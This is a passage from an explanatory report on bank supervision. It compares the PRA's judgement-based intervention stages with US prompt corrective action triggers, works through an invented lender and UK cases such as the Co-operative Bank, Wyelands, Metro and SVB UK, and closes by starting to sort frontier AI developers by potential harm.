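The Bank of England could instead transfer Ashdale to a buyer. It expects to use transfers mainly for banks with £25 billion to £40 billion of assets, but it can transfer a smaller bank if the public interest requires it. A 2025 change in the law made it easier to find buyers. The Bank of England can now require the FSCS to supply capital for a failed bank that is being transferred, after shareholders and holders of the bank's regulatory capital have taken losses. The FSCS would probably borrow the money and then recover it through a levy on the industry.

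Suppose one of Ashdale's bidders would return if the FSCS guaranteed up to £150 million of losses on the developers' loans. Savers would keep their accounts without interruption, and those above the insured limit would lose nothing. But healthy banks might have to pay for those losses, partly to protect people who had chosen to leave large sums uninsured. Insolvency looks like the better choice unless savers at similar lenders are also starting to panic, in which case a quiet transfer might be worth the money. It would be a tempting mistake to follow the strategy chosen in calmer times without checking whether it still fits.

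Birchley would need different treatment even if it had the same balance sheet, because paying its own depositors within seven days would not help the customers of the forty firms that rely on it for payments. If nobody would buy it over a weekend, the Bank of England could move the business to a bridge bank for up to two years, or longer if necessary. That would give the forty firms time to switch to Birchley's rivals.

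## Choosing between judgement and fixed numerical triggers

When PRA supervisors move a bank to Stage 3 of the Proactive Intervention Framework (PIF), no rule prescribes their next step. In the US, a bank's capital ratios determine what its regulator has to do, under a system called prompt corrective action. Congress introduced it in 1991. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s, critics had accused federal regulators of acting too late against failing institutions and leaving the deposit insurance fund to pay.

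### The US capital categories

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises nationally chartered banks, and its *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013) is the version of the rule that applies to them. The table gives its five categories and the main ratios in force in June 2026.

| Category | Total capital ratio | Tier 1 ratio | CET1 ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
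| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

Tier 1 capital is CET1 plus some other permanent capital, and total capital also includes items such as certain long-term debts. The leverage ratio here is Tier 1 capital divided by average total assets. A bank must meet the minimum for all four ratios to be well or adequately capitalised, so one low ratio is enough to lower its category. The largest banks must also pass a second leverage test. These categories measure how close a bank is to failure, as the PIF's five stages do, and are unrelated to the PRA's impact categories.

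Each category carries a minimum response, which comes on top of the restrictions in the categories above it.

| Category | What must follow |
|---|---|
| Adequately capitalised | The bank needs permission to raise deposits through brokers, and cannot pay interest far above the market rate |
| Undercapitalised | The bank submits a plan to restore its capital within 45 days, limits its growth and seeks approval before expanding |
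| Significantly undercapitalised | The bank restricts senior executives' pay, and the regulator imposes at least one more measure, such as a new board or a sale of shares |
| Critically undercapitalised | The regulator appoints a receiver or conservator within 90 days, unless it and the deposit insurer agree that something else would protect the fund better |

A receiver sells or winds up the bank, while a conservator runs it temporarily. *Early intervention regimes for weak banks* (Svoronos, 2018), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes a further deadline, under which a bank that has been critically undercapitalised for 270 days must go into receivership unless it meets strict conditions, including a positive net worth. An undercapitalised bank that misses the deadline for its plan faces the restrictions that apply to a significantly undercapitalised one.

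US examiners can still use their judgement. The regulator may downgrade a well-capitalised bank to adequately capitalised, or make an adequately capitalised or undercapitalised bank follow some of the rules for the next category down. It can do this if the bank is in an unsafe condition, or has not corrected a poor examination rating for its assets, management, earnings or liquidity. The bank first gets notice and the chance of a hearing. The regulator cannot use this power to declare a bank critically undercapitalised, which depends only on the 2% figure.

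A US bank also knows its category, because the category takes effect when the bank's quarterly report is due, when it receives an examination report or when the regulator writes to it. The bank generally may not mention the category in its advertising. The PRA, by contrast, does not routinely tell a bank its PIF stage.

### Canada's published stages

Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, publishes a Guide to Intervention with four stages. According to Svoronos, the guide describes the conditions in which the supervisor is likely to take particular measures, and how it will share information with the deposit insurer. Banks and investors can therefore predict roughly what a deteriorating bank will face. But the supervisor is not required to act when a bank's capital falls to a set ratio, and it uses judgement to decide when to move a bank to another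 stage.

Canada falls between the UK and the US, but much closer to the UK. Like Canada's supervisor, the PRA publishes its stages and the actions it may take at each, so the two countries differ more in detail than in principle. Svoronos argues that supervisors can get some of the predictability of fixed rules just by disclosing their expectations in advance. Disclosure does less to prevent delay, because a supervisor who has published a guide can still decide that a bank has not reached the next stage.

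According to Toronto Centre's training note *Turning Risk Assessments Into Supervisory Actions* (2019), many supervisors use stages like these to link the level of risk to the type of action it may justify. The note's version also accounts for the problems that would follow if a high-impact firm ceased to be viable, which the PRA deliberately leaves out of the PIF.

### Ashdale under the US ratios

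Ashdale, the invented £8 billion mortgage lender, was at Stage 4 of the PIF when its CET1 ratio had fallen to 9.5% and depositors were withdrawing 8% of their money each month. On the US CET1 measure alone, it would still be well capitalised. Its £352 million of capital would have to fall by £111 million to reach the 6.5% minimum for that category, and by £185 million to reach 4.5%, below which it would be undercapitalised.

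The full US test is somewhat stricter. If all Ashdale's capital is CET1, its total capital ratio is also 9.5%, just short of the 10% required for the top category. With £7.4 billion of deposits and no other debts, it has about £7.75 billion of assets, so its leverage ratio is 4.5%, which is also too low. Ashdale would therefore be adequately capitalised. It would need permission to replace its departing savers with deposits from brokers, a useful restriction, but it would not yet have to submit a capital plan or limit its growth.

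Capital ratios are especially poor at detecting a run. When Ashdale pays out £592 million in the first month, it uses cash, which has a risk weight of zero, so its CET1 ratio does not change. Its leverage ratio improves from 4.5% to 4.9%, because the bank has the same capital and fewer assets. (The improvement would appear more slowly under the US rule, which averages assets over a quarter.) The ratios also lag behind loan losses, since capital falls only when a bank records a loss.

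The Ashdale example shows that a bank can be in serious danger while its capital ratios are acceptable, but it does not show that judgement always works sooner than fixed triggers. The UK supervisors in the example questioned the reported ratio of 16.0%, and less curious supervisors would have left Ashdale at Stage 1. The FSA was free to act early at Northern Rock but did not.

The comparison also depends on where the authorities set the trigger. A fixed trigger at 13.5% would have caught Ashdale as soon as it corrected its returns, when its ratio was 13.4%, but a trigger that high might also catch many healthy banks. Both countries also combine judgement with fixed triggers. US examiners could have given Ashdale's management a poor rating over the misreported loans and lowered the bank's category if the board failed to fix the problem. In the UK, Ashdale would face automatic limits on dividends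 and bonuses with a ratio of 9.5%, because it would be using its public buffers.

### Prompt corrective action in the financial crisis

The crisis that began in 2007 was the first serious test of the US system. In *Bank Regulation* (2011), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, followed the 569 banks that entered one of the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010.

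| Position in September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalised or on the official list of problem banks | 223 |
| Merged or dissolved at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund | 46 |
| Open, no longer undercapitalised and not on the problem list | 30 |

Only about one bank in 19 had clearly recovered. All 270 failures cost the deposit insurance fund money, and 25 more banks failed without entering the three lowest categories. Svoronos cites another official count, in which 291 of 489 banks failed. He dates it to March 2010, which seems too early because his total of 325 failures is higher than GAO's total from six months later.

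The median loss to the fund was 27.7% of a bank's assets for the banks that had gone through prompt corrective action and 29.1% for the 25 that had not. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower for the first group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the comparison is weak. The second group was small, and its banks tended to be larger and may have had more capital and less cash. The comparison also leaves out any bank that raised capital to stay clear of the triggers and never got into trouble. Officials at the deposit insurer told GAO that banks often hold extra capital for this reason.

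The evidence that the triggers fired late is stronger. Of the 270 banks that failed after entering the system, 40% were significantly or critically undercapitalised when they first entered it. Nearly half failed within two quarters. A 45-day deadline for a capital plan is of little use when the bank may fail within a few months.

But the supervisors were often late too, even though they could have acted at any time. GAO found that 82.5% of 252 failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list within two years of failing. The median bank on a list had been there for 631 days. In a separate group of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure, and 28% received none until the last 90. Regulators then acted earlier, and the figures fell to about 22% and 8% among banks in the sample that failed after June 2009.

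In many of these cases, the regulators had suspected a problem for over a year and had legal powers to deal with it, so better detection alone would not have been enough. The figures make the warnings look clearer than they were, because they cover only banks that failed. A watch list that also contained hundreds of banks with nothing seriously wrong would have been much less useful.

GAO also tested whether other measures gave earlier warning. Its model used capital, earnings, bad loans, easily sold securities and reliance on unstable funding, and a later version added the concentration of a bank's lending. An increase of one standard deviation in bad loans raised the estimated chance of failure over the next year from 2.8% to 7.8%. Using figures from early 2008, the model estimated an average 20% chance of failure within a year for banks that later failed without reaching the capital triggers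 for prompt corrective action, compared with 3% for healthy banks.

GAO recommended that regulators consider non-capital triggers. The regulators raised the capital ratios in 2013, but GAO reported that they had not added any non-capital triggers by June 2015. In the 2026 text of the OCC rule, all the automatic triggers are still capital ratios.

### What it costs to close a bank late

Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, estimated how much the deposit insurer lost by closing failed banks too slowly. They compared the actual cost of 433 US commercial bank closures between 2007 and 2014 with the cost under a stricter, hypothetical closure rule. Delay could have accounted for as much as $18.5 billion of the $49.8 billion total, or 37%. On average, the banks had crossed the study's 2% threshold 12 to 18 months before they closed.

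US law already had a 2% closure rule, but it used reported capital, and banks had been slow to write down their bad loans. Cole and White therefore want regulators to make banks recognise losses sooner. If they are right, a fixed trigger needs supervisors who are willing to challenge the figures it uses.

The $18.5 billion is an upper estimate and depends on hindsight. The sample contains only banks that closed, so it leaves out any that would have crossed the stricter line and then recovered. Closing those banks would also have imposed costs on their owners and borrowers, and perhaps on the insurance fund.

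Delay can also affect the wider economy. *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* compares US states where weak banks were treated more or less leniently during the savings and loan crisis. States in worse economic trouble might have had both more leniency and deeper recessions, so the study uses differences in how widely one type of bank charter had spread in the 1800s, which affected leniency in the 1980s. The more lenient states at first had more lending and property activity, but had larger falls in property, credit and output after the leniency ended in 1989. The study estimates that stricter policy could have avoided the recession of 1990 and 1991. That is a strong conclusion to draw from differences between states, and it holds only if the old charters affected the later economy through leniency alone. But an early gain followed by a larger loss helps to explain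 why delay is tempting.

*Optimal forbearance of bank resolution*, however, gives a theoretical reason not to treat the earliest possible closure as the ideal. It models a regulator who watches depositors withdraw after bad news and must decide when to step in. In the model, the best time depends on how much of the deposits is insured, and fast intervention cannot both minimise public losses and be the best policy overall. This does not show that regulators usually wait for the right length of time.

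### Why supervisors wait, and how banks respond to rules

Judgement lets a supervisor use information that is not yet in the accounts and choose a remedy that fits the problem. Ashdale needed to stop lending to developers, but another bank with the same ratio might need a new computer system. Supervisors can also act quietly. In InvestmentNews' *Biggest bounced check ever as bank failures cost U.S. $88B*, Dan Stipano, speaking for US regulators, said they obtain 95% of corrective action "seamlessly and efficiently". This is an official's estimate of his own side's success, but a bank that fixes its problem in private avoids the risk of a run.

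The same freedom allows supervisors to do nothing. According to Svoronos, they may delay because they fear that strong action will destabilise the bank, don't want to admit that their policy is failing, or want firmer evidence. The bank's managers will encourage them to wait, as Ashdale's directors did. A supervisor who acts has to defend the decision immediately, while the harm from waiting may not appear until someone else has the job.

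A fixed trigger makes it easier to resist this pressure, because the supervisor can say that the law requires it to act. US regulators told GAO that the rules helped state officials close banks when others were pressing them not to. They also said the 90-day deadline gave possible buyers time to examine a failing bank, which led to higher bids. Rules also make it harder to treat similar banks differently, although large banks are a partial exception. Svoronos found that US regulators had applied prompt corrective action mainly to smaller banks, and that larger ones usually came under intensive discretionary supervision before they reached a trigger.

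Banks near a trigger have a strong reason to hide their losses. Between 2008 and November 2010, 43% of the banks with the second-worst supervisory rating from the US deposit insurer, and 50% of those with the worst, had to make material corrections to their regulatory reports. Some of the errors may have been honest, but reported capital ratios were least reliable at the banks where the regulator most needed them. A rule that relies on unverified capital figures gives managers months to gamble on a recovery.

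Rules can also cause harm when they work as intended. News that a bank has hit a trigger may put off new investors and could start a run, just as publishing its PIF stage could. One industry group complained to GAO that the US system stops banks from using their spare capital in a recession, which is when they need it. Acting early on judgement also has drawbacks. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Verner, 2026), a set of conference slides, lists excessive restriction of credit among the criticisms of supervisors, alongside missed risks and delay.

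Judgement is therefore more useful while the bank still looks healthy, when there is little to learn from the figures and a tailored fix is inexpensive. A fixed rule is more useful when the bank is close to failing, because the facts are clearer and everyone involved has a reason to delay.

### A number that forces a decision

One way to combine judgement with fixed triggers is to let supervisors act whenever they are worried, but require a formal decision when a bank crosses a published number. The number would not determine the outcome of that decision. For Ashdale, the rule might be that if the CET1 ratio falls below 12.5%, a committee from outside the supervisory team has ten working days to intervene or explain in writing why it will not. The table shows how this invented rule would perform in four situations, each starting from £496 million of capital.

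| What happens at Ashdale | What the 12.5% trigger adds |
|---|---|
| Supervisors find the misreported loans and act at once | Nothing, because they are already ahead of it |
| Supervisors know about the loans but keep waiting for better evidence | A decision after £33 million of losses |
| Nobody has found the misreported loans | A decision after £108 million of losses, when the true ratio is 10.5% |
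| Depositors leave before the bank has recorded any losses | Nothing, because the ratio does not move |

The trigger is most useful in the second case, which resembles the US banks that spent more than a year on watch lists. It helps less when the data are bad, and not at all in a run. The authorities could add a second trigger for withdrawals, such as a 5% fall in deposits in a month, which Ashdale would hit before the month ended.

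More triggers mean more false alarms. Suppose a regulator supervises 200 healthy banks and each trigger wrongly goes off for 3% of them in a quarter. One trigger produces six false alarms, but four independent triggers produce about 23. The policy would soon be intolerable if every false alarm forced the regulator to restrict a bank's growth. If the regulator only has to make a decision, and each decision takes five days of staff time, the false alarms take up 115 working days a quarter, or about two full-time staff. A regulator can therefore set its triggers to go off earlier if they require only a decision.

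The European Union has used a version of this design since 2014. Its supervisors score banks from 1 to 5, and the triggers include an overall score of 4, or an overall score of 3 combined with a 4 for capital, liquidity, governance or business model. Svoronos explains that when a bank hits a trigger, the supervisor must investigate, decide whether to intervene and document the decision, but does not have to take any particular measure.

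According to the financial magazine The Asset, the European Banking Authority found that supervisors had made limited use of these special powers, and that almost half had instead used their ordinary powers over capital, which overlap with the special ones. The Authority thought this might mean that the new powers had improved crisis prevention less than lawmakers had hoped. Limited use does not prove that the design failed, however, because those supervisors may have solved the same problems with their ordinary powers.

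A trigger based on supervisors' own scores also has a weakness, because a supervisor who does not want to act can avoid the trigger by giving the bank a 3. Capital and deposit figures are harder for supervisors to adjust, although the bank can still misreport them. A good design would use at least one number from outside the supervisory team and require someone to check the bank's figures as the bank approached the trigger.

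A committee can also formally decide to do nothing, and repeat that decision every quarter. The US 90-day rule makes this harder, because a critically undercapitalised bank can avoid it only if two agencies agree and record their reasons, so delay takes more effort than action. Ashdale's rule could similarly have a second line at 10.5%, where new lending to developers and all dividends would stop automatically unless two separate authorities agreed in writing to let them continue. On the corrected figures, the bank would cross that line after losing £108 million, £36 million before it reached Stage 4. If it still had not corrected its risk weights, it would cross the line only after losing about £170 million.

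## What public cases show about early intervention

Real banks are harder to judge than Ashdale because the PRA does not publish their stages in the Proactive Intervention Framework (PIF). Outsiders have to piece each case together from enforcement notices, official reviews and evidence to Parliament.

In an enforcement notice, the PRA describes what a bank did wrong, often after the bank has agreed to settle, and says little about what supervisors missed. An independent review does examine the supervisors, but governments order one only after something has gone badly wrong. Banks that fixed their problems early seldom appear in either kind of document, so the public record probably leaves out most of the PRA's successes. No official source appears to have published the PIF stage of any of the banks below.

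### The Co-operative Bank

In June 2013, less than three months after it began work, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) announced that the Co-operative Bank needed another £1.5 billion of capital. It measured the shortfall against a core capital ratio of 7%, according to its *PRA statements on bank capital and leverage ratios*. The bank belonged to the Co-operative Group, a customer-owned business that also sold food, insurance and funeral services.

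The best account of the supervision is Zelmer's *Independent Review of the Prudential Supervision of The Co-operative Bank Plc* (2019). The Treasury ordered the review, and the PRA appointed Mark Zelmer, a former deputy head of Canada's bank supervisor, to conduct it. He read the internal files and met 22 people, but found few records of meetings between the bank and senior FSA officials. Most of the events happened under the FSA, before the PIF existed, so the case is a test of acting early rather than of the PIF.

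| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2009 | The bank merges with the Britannia Building Society and goes on the FSA's Watchlist |
| Late 2009 | FSA specialists estimate future losses on its business loans |
| August 2010 | The FSA takes the bank off the Watchlist |
| June 2012 | The FSA puts it back on |
| December 2012 | The FSA writes to large lenders about provisions for bad loans |
| June 2013 | The PRA announces the £1.5 billion shortfall |
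| December 2013 | The bank completes its recapitalisation |

The Watchlist was the regulator's list of the firms that worried it most. It shows when senior staff thought the bank needed special attention, although it is not a PIF stage.

The merger was itself an early intervention, which prevented Britannia's failure partly by moving its bad loans to the Co-operative Bank. The FSA feared that Britannia's failure would destroy confidence in building societies generally, and the authorities had few good ways to handle a failing lender. The FSA therefore approved the merger knowing that the combined bank might need more capital, and insisted on narrowing the clauses that would have let the Co-operative Bank pull out. Zelmer thought this left the Co-operative Bank "relatively defenceless".

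It soon had a good idea of how bad they were. In late 2009 its specialists examined £8.4 billion of the merged bank's loans to businesses. They expected losses of £990 million over five years if the economy followed the consensus forecast, and £1.1 billion in a harsher scenario, where the loss rate was 18% on Britannia's loans and 10% on the Co-operative Bank's own. The bank had set aside reserves for some of Britannia's losses at the merger, so not all of these losses would have reduced its capital.

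The specialists also rated refinancing risk at Britannia as high. Suppose a landlord borrowed £8 million against a building worth £10 million at the time, and has always paid the interest on time. The loan looks healthy until it falls due, but if the building is then worth only £7 million, no other lender will refinance the full £8 million.

This explains why standard indicators gave so little warning. Zelmer had the PRA compare the bank with its peers, and the bank's share of impaired loans was unremarkable. In 2010 and 2011 its charges for bad loans were lower than those of the four largest UK banks. These figures alone would have given a supervisor no reason to worry, but the FSA also had its own specialists' report.

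#### How the FSA lost the thread

The FSA wanted an outside expert to look more closely at the loans. It decided that a formal skilled person report would take too long, so the bank hired PwC, Britannia's former auditors, and agreed the scope of the review with them. The review did not explicitly cover whether the bank had valued its loans properly or set aside enough for losses. PwC reported in 2010 and raised no major concerns about the loans, and the FSA added nothing to the bank's minimum capital requirement for credit risk.

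In the summer of 2010 the FSA set capital requirements and a buffer that left the bank with £193 million to spare. The buffer would have been much larger without the credit the FSA gave for £1.15 billion of steps the bank said it could take in a crisis. Zelmer doubted that the bank could have taken them in time. If the FSA had refused all the credit and raised the buffer pound for pound, the £193 million surplus would have been a £957 million shortfall, almost three years before the PRA announced one.

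Instead the FSA took the bank off the Watchlist in August, lowered its risk score for capital by one notch in September, and scheduled the next capital review for the second quarter of 2012. It raised the score again in March and September 2011 as the bank used up part of its buffer.

The supervisors acted, but they had too much to do. Their letter of May 2010 listed 12 items for the bank to act on, and over the next two years they also dealt with its governance, a liquidity reporting error, a new computer system and its bid for 632 branches of Lloyds. In 2010 the team had five permanent staff, and three more joined later that year. It was also responsible for two insurers in the same group, and had no permanent manager for much of the year. The FSA had graded the bank as one of its highest-impact firms but gave it fewer supervisors than the largest banking groups, so a high grade did not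 guarantee enough attention.

Zelmer compares the supervisors' task to that of a doctor, who must first treat whatever might kill the patient. Better governance would have improved the bank's future lending, but it could not repair the loans already on the books, which needed capital.

The FSA also missed a chance to step in over the bank's computer spending. In 2010 the bank changed how it accounted for the cost of its new system, so that the spending no longer reduced its capital straight away. It told the FSA, and Zelmer found no sign that anyone there objected. When the bank later abandoned the project, it had to write off the cost just as its loan losses were rising. The write-offs, compensation and other costs of past misconduct came to more than £600 million, and the FSA's stress tests had not fully identified them.

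#### The letter that exposed the losses

A 2012 review of commercial property lending at 13 firms finally showed that property loans that borrowers would struggle to refinance were equal to 134% of the Co-operative Bank's core capital, against an average of 70%.

In December 2012, the FSA wrote to the bank and 20 other large lenders about how to calculate their provisions. FSA staff told Zelmer that they had not expected the letter to change much. But the bank reviewed £3.4 billion of loans, and its provisions rose from £115 million to £469 million in its 2012 accounts. The FSA had been supervising the bank for three years before this letter brought its losses into the open.

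The Co-operative Bank dropped its bid for the Lloyds branches in April 2013, and on 9 May the rating agency Moody's cut its credit rating by six levels, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2015). The bank's *Pillar 3 disclosure 2013* reports that its core capital ratio fell by 3.9 percentage points, to 4.9% at the end of June. The ratio was therefore 8.8% before the fall, so a fixed trigger at 7% would have given no warning until the bank recognised its losses.

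The bank filled the gap by restructuring its debts, and the Co-operative Group lost full ownership. In 2017 five US hedge funds agreed a second rescue, worth £700 million, according to City A.M.'s *Regulator left Co-operative Bank 'defenceless' by regulator in Britannia merger*.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2015) records that regulators had repeatedly pointed out weaknesses in how the bank organised and controlled its affairs, and that the bank had not fixed them properly or in time. Staff often overrode the lending rules and did not regularly revalue the property securing the bank's loans. The bank also failed to tell the regulators about two planned changes to its senior management. These failings justified a fine of £121.86 million, but the PRA did not impose it because taking capital from a weak bank would not have made it safer.

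It is hard to say what earlier action would have achieved. The notice concludes that nobody can determine whether the bank could have avoided the shortfall. Many of the bad loans dated from before the merger, and a bank owned by a mutual cannot simply sell shares to the public. The wider group put in £347 million between 2010 and 2012, less than a quarter of what the bank turned out to need. A tougher demand in 2010 might only have brought the crisis forward. But it would have given the owners three more years to sell businesses or shrink the bank, and would probably have stopped the bank from spending two of those years trying to buy hundreds of branches.

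Zelmer was satisfied that the authorities had dealt with most of these problems by 2019. The PRA had more specialists, and since 2017 it had run its own checks of loan quality at major banks on a rolling three-year cycle. But he was struck by how little internal guidance supervisors had on assessing risk, as opposed to following procedure. This lack of guidance matters more for a regulator that relies on judgement than for one that relies on fixed ratios.

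### Wyelands Bank

Wyelands became part of the GFG Alliance, Sanjeev Gupta's steel and energy group, in December 2016. It planned to start by lending to businesses that GFG introduced and then find customers of its own, but it never really managed the second step.

A bank may not normally lend more than 25% of its eligible capital to one client or group of connected clients. The rule stops one borrower's collapse from causing the bank to fail. It matters most when the borrower is connected to the bank's owner, who may press the bank to lend on easy terms. Wyelands went well over the limit through complex transactions and did not report this to the PRA, because its controls had not identified the connections.

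The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the bank had also indirectly funded part of its own capital. A bank can do this, for example, by lending £10 million to a company with ties to the bank's owner. The company passes the money to the owner, who uses it to buy £10 million of new shares in the bank. The bank then reports £10 million more capital, but that capital is backed only by the loan. If the loan goes bad, the capital disappears when the bank needs it.

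In September 2019 the PRA required Wyelands to limit its exposure to GFG and connected parties. By March 2020 the bank had stopped making new loans and begun winding down. In March 2021 the PRA ordered it to repay its depositors, and it did. The order came within days of the collapse of Greensill Capital, a finance company that GFG depended on heavily.

This was a success for depositors. The bank repaid them itself, and the PRA had restricted the bank's lending before GFG's difficulties became front-page news. It is also the closest public case to the early closure that Ashdale's directors could have chosen.

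When the PRA censured the bank in April 2023, Sam Woods called its supervisory action "swift", but the breaches had begun in December 2016, almost three years before the first requirement mentioned in the announcement. The PRA has not said when its supervisors first suspected the breaches. The supervisors may have been unaware for much of that time, because the bank was sending them the wrong figures, or they may have been waiting for proof. The remedy would be better checks on data in the first case and a deadline for decisions in the second.

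Wyelands more than once broke formal requirements that the PRA had imposed on it. A supervisor who restricts a badly run bank therefore has to check that the bank is complying, using figures from a source other than the department that got them wrong before.

The PRA decided that the breaches deserved a fine of £8.5 million but waived it because the bank had very little money left. The PRA did fine the former chief executive, Iain Mark Hunter, £118,808 in January 2024. Wyelands gave up its authorisation that April, according to the PRA's *PRA takes action against former notified non-executive director of Wyelands Bank Plc*. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2025) fined that director, George Jay Hambro, £72,000, more than five years after the conduct it describes. Because notices can take this long, any close calls of the past two or three years may not be public yet.

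### Metro Bank

Metro Bank's troubles began with the same kind of mistake as Ashdale's. In January 2019 it disclosed that it had given some commercial property and buy-to-let loans too low a risk weight. Correcting this added about £900 million to its risk-weighted assets. A bank with a capital requirement of 12% would need another £108 million of capital to cover that increase.

The news did damage far out of proportion to the sums involved. Metro's shares lost more than a third of their value in a day. In May, false rumours about the bank led worried customers to queue at some of its branches, shortly before it raised £375 million from investors. The PRA fined it about £5.4 million in December 2021 for failings in its regulatory reporting.

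The error was public, so this case gives some idea of what might happen if the PRA announced that a bank had moved to a worse stage. Customers were alarmed, but the bank survived. This is weak evidence that publication is safe, because Metro's investors were willing to put in new money within four months. The same announcement could have caused Ashdale to fail, because its owners refused to invest.

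Metro was in difficulty again by the autumn of 2023. It had hoped to use its own models to calculate the risk weights on its mortgages, which would have reduced the capital it needed. In September it announced that the PRA would not approve the models that year. Its shares fell sharply on reports that it was looking for money. Over a weekend in October it agreed to raise £325 million in new capital and refinance £600 million of debt, and the Colombian investor Jaime Gilinski Bacal became its majority owner.

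The PRA may have hastened this crisis by holding back approval, but a regulator would need a good reason to trust the models of a bank that had recently got simpler calculations wrong. Investors, not the deposit insurer, paid for the rescue. The public record does not show what supervisors asked Metro to do in the four and a half years between its two emergencies, or how much of it the bank did, and testing the PIF would require that information.

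### SVB UK's two days

Silicon Valley Bank UK (SVB UK) served technology and life sciences companies. Its US parent collapsed on Friday 10 March 2023, and customers withdrew roughly £3 billion from the UK bank that day, close to a third of its deposits. That evening the Bank of England announced that it intended to put SVB UK into insolvency, explaining that the firm had a limited presence in the UK and performed no functions critical to the financial system. By Monday morning the Bank of England had instead used its resolution powers to sell SVB UK to HSBC for £1.

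SVB UK's impact category is not public, but the bank must have looked fairly unimportant on the PRA's criteria. It was small, other banks did not depend on it for payments, and many rivals offered business accounts.

It was dangerous because of who its customers were. Suppose a bank has 3,000 business customers with £2 million each. Deposit insurance at the time covered £85,000 per customer, so the FSCS would pay out £255 million on £6 billion of deposits, or about 4%. A company with 30 employees and a monthly payroll of £150,000 would receive enough for about 17 days' wages. For the rest, it would have to wait for a liquidator to sell the bank's loans. It might get nearly all its money back, but it could go bust first, and so could thousands of others in the same industry in the same month.

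The usual supervisory measures of size and interconnectedness do not capture this. A savings bank of the same size might have 200,000 customers, almost all fully insured, for whom its failure would be a nuisance. Any impact score would be more useful if it included the number of uninsured business customers and their share of one industry.

Officials' assessment of the harm probably changed over the weekend, at least in part because company founders spent two days explaining what would happen to their payrolls. The transfer had to pass the public interest test for using resolution powers, and the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, was warning of a serious risk to the technology sector. The sale alone does not prove that officials had misjudged the harm on Friday. The Bank of England may have had no buyer on Friday and found one by Monday, and a buyer that takes every deposit at no cost to the taxpayer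 is better than insolvency even if insolvency would do only modest damage.

A plan based on a bank's category can turn out to be wrong when the bank fails, and SVB UK's customers were saved because the authorities were free to depart from theirs. The next small bank to fail may not find a willing buyer, as SVB UK did in HSBC. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2024) described SVB UK's resolution as effective and supported new tools for handling small bank failures, which Parliament provided in 2025.

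The weekend is a poor test of early intervention because the first public sign of danger came from another country and the bank went from ordinary business to resolution within days. Supervisors could have reduced the damage in advance, for instance by pressing the bank to rely less on large uninsured deposits from one industry, but the public record doesn't show whether they tried.

### Credit unions

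The lowest impact category, mostly credit unions, has a much longer record of failures. These cases get little publicity outside the towns affected.

There were about 600 credit unions when the PRA was preparing to take over and 352 in January 2026, so roughly 4% disappeared each year. The failure rate is far lower, since many small credit unions merge with a neighbour or close in good order. If one disappearance in five were a failure, which is a guess, there would have been about 50 failures in 13 years, and a typical credit union would have had a little under a 1% chance of failing in any given year. The FSCS announces each default by name, so a researcher could replace the guess with a count.

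A base rate like this helps in judging the supervisor. At 0.8% a year, about three of 352 credit unions would fail in a normal year, so a newspaper story about one failure would be no evidence that the PRA was supervising badly. Ten failures in a year would be worth investigating. If most failed credit unions had triggered an automated alert six months earlier, that would suggest low-cost supervision was working about as well as anyone could expect.

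The FSCS's payouts to savers are mainly evidence about the resolution track. A saver who gets her money back within a week has been well protected, but her credit union has still closed, and we can't tell from the payment whether a supervisor's visit two years earlier would have prevented the closure.

### Which warning came first

| Bank | First warning in the public record | What the supervisor did about it | How it ended |
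|---|---|---|---|
| Co-operative Bank | The FSA's estimates of loan losses, 2009 | Ordered reviews, then turned to other problems | £1.5 billion shortfall and new owners |
| Wyelands | Too much lending to its owner's group, 2019 | Limited the lending, then ordered repayment of deposits | Wound down with depositors repaid |
| Metro Bank | Wrong risk weights, 2019 | Fined the bank; its other demands are mostly unknown | Investors refinanced it in 2023 |
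| SVB UK | Withdrawals after its parent's collapse, March 2023 | Planned an insolvency, then arranged a sale | Sold within a weekend |

The first warning did not come from a fall in the reported capital ratio in any of these cases. At the Co-operative Bank the ratio fell years after the FSA knew about the loans, and at Wyelands and Metro the figures behind it were wrong. This fits the American evidence that capital triggers fire late. But four banks are too few to prove it, and they may not be representative. A falling ratio is easy to see, so supervisors may deal with most banks whose trouble starts that way before anyone outside notices. The banks that become public scandals would then be those whose problems did not show in the ratio.

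It is harder to tell where bad governance falls in the sequence. In its notices on the Co-operative Bank and Wyelands, the PRA traced the trouble to weak controls, which suggests that supervisors are right to move a bank to Stage 2 for poor governance alone. But the PRA wrote those notices already knowing the outcome. Many banks have a weak board or careless record-keeping and never come close to failing, and nobody writes notices explaining why.

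The Co-operative Bank is the best evidence that information is not enough. The FSA had the loss estimates, a high impact grade for the bank and every power it needed, but still took three years to get the losses recognised. The best evidence that early restrictions can work comes from Wyelands, a small bank that the PRA could let close. Of the three cases since the PIF began, Wyelands is also the only one where the public record shows the PRA limiting a bank's business before the final crisis. The record does not show whether a change of PIF stage was connected to those restrictions.

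## Sorting AI developers by the harm they could cause

SVB UK was a small bank, yet its failure could have left thousands of companies unable to pay their staff, so measuring size alone can miss the harm a bank could cause. Anyone assigning impact categories to AI developers also has to work out what to measure, without a long history of failures to learn from.

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. For such a company, the nearest equivalent of a bank's impact is the harm that could follow if its safeguards failed. The quality of those safeguards belongs on a separate scale. Otherwise a developer with a very dangerous model and good security would get the same grade as one with a harmless model and no security.

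A criminal could use a model to attack computer networks or make a weapon, or a model could do serious damage that nobody intended. A model that millions of people and businesses rely on could also break down, or someone could tamper with it. The size of a developer's business is a reasonable guide to the damage a breakdown would cause, but it is a worse guide to the damage from criminal use, because an attack may need only one customer.

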